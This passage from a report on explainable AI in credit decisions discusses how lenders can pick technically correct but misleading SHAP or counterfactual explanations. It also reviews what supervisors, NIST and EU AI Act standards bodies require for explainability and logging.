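*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations from adversarial ones. A company that builds a skin cancer detection system wants its explanations to help the doctors who use it, while a bank that has refused someone a loan may prefer to give her an explanation that she cannot use against the bank.

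The bank can choose among many technically correct explanations, so it does not have to lie. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data. The bank can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different SHAP values for the same person. Some methods use unrealistic cases to calculate explanations, so someone who wants to deceive can alter the explanations by changing how the model treats those cases, without changing its decisions about real people.

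The choice of reference group is especially open to abuse. In an artificial example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues compared a person first with her own group and then with everyone, and the attribution moved almost entirely from one feature to another. If a lender deducts 10 points from women's scores but calculates a woman's SHAP values by comparing her only with other women, her sex gets a value of 0 because it is the same as theirs. The SHAP values would be correct, but they would not show the discrimination.

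Bordt and colleagues then conclude that an outside examiner does not need the explanations. To check whether the explanations match the model, the examiner has to be able to run it, and anyone who can run the model can test it for discrimination directly.

That is persuasive for a regulator investigating discrimination, but an applicant still needs a letter because she cannot run the model herself. Direct testing also makes the letter more useful to her. If the lender writes that it refused her because of her income, an examiner can change her income in the model to check whether that is true. The conflict of interest is also weaker when the applicant wants advice, because a lender makes money from people who become reliable borrowers but has much less reason to help her prove discrimination.

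Outside examination requires access. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a court or data protection authority can see information that a company withholds as a trade secret. Article 74 of the AI Act gives the authorities that supervise high-risk systems access to documentation and training data, and to source code if other checks are not enough. Bordt and colleagues say researchers still need to establish what an examiner can learn by running a model. They add that even an examiner who sees everything may be unable to show that one reasonable choice of settings was wrong.

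If society is unwilling to give companies this much discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no alternative to forbidding black boxes and requiring interpretable or otherwise constrained models, as Rudin proposes for high-stakes decisions. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict. When several formulas predict equally well, a lender could still choose the one that suits it best. But with a published formula, the woman in the example could see the 10-point deduction.

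### What supervisors and standards bodies ask for

For banks, the authority under Article 74 is normally the financial supervisor, which already examines how they control their models. In December 2024, Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, made explainability one of its key points for banks that use AI, according to *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss banking-law commentary on cdbf.ch. The Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute published advice for supervisors in *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). According to cdbf.ch, the paper warns that applying existing rules strictly would in effect prohibit the most advanced models. It recommends asking for more explainability where a model is complex or its use is critical, so an internal chatbot would need less than a system that directly affects customers.

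The paper also suggests that supervisors may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks manage the risks. Where banks use models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could limit complex models to certain kinds of loan or set a minimum for the calculated capital. These safeguards protect the bank and its depositors, but a capital minimum does not help someone who has been refused a loan. Even if supervisors tolerate some opacity in a bank's risk management, the lender must still explain a refusal under the Consumer Credit Directive.

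The United States has voluntary guidance that applies beyond banking. In 2021, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles: a system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should accurately reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for. The principles do not specify a metric or a passing score.

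European technical standards could eventually be more specific. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the AI Act on subjects including record keeping, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the Act.

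The transparency standard has been slow to arrive. An earlier plan, listed by Serbia's standards institute (ISS) in *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), put logging, transparency and human oversight in one document. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), covers only logging. Transparency and human oversight are now in a separate part, which ISS registered as a new project in March 2026. According to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), this part will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that market AI systems or put them into service.

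Standards for logging are further ahead. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the European draft had gone out for comment and that a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version. Good logs would also help with explanations, because a lender cannot calculate a counterfactual for an old decision without knowing which model and data produced it.

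To save time, CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their approval process. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that receives a positive response at the comment stage can skip the final vote, and the drafting committee will deal with any comments in the next version. The two bodies call this change exceptional and temporary. Companies could have to follow a first version with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

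Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could supply Explanation Cards with their instructions under Article 13, and that deployers could use the cards to write explanations for the people affected. A transparency standard could require this, but the Commission requested one on the information that providers give to deployers, not on what a lender must tell an applicant under Article 86.
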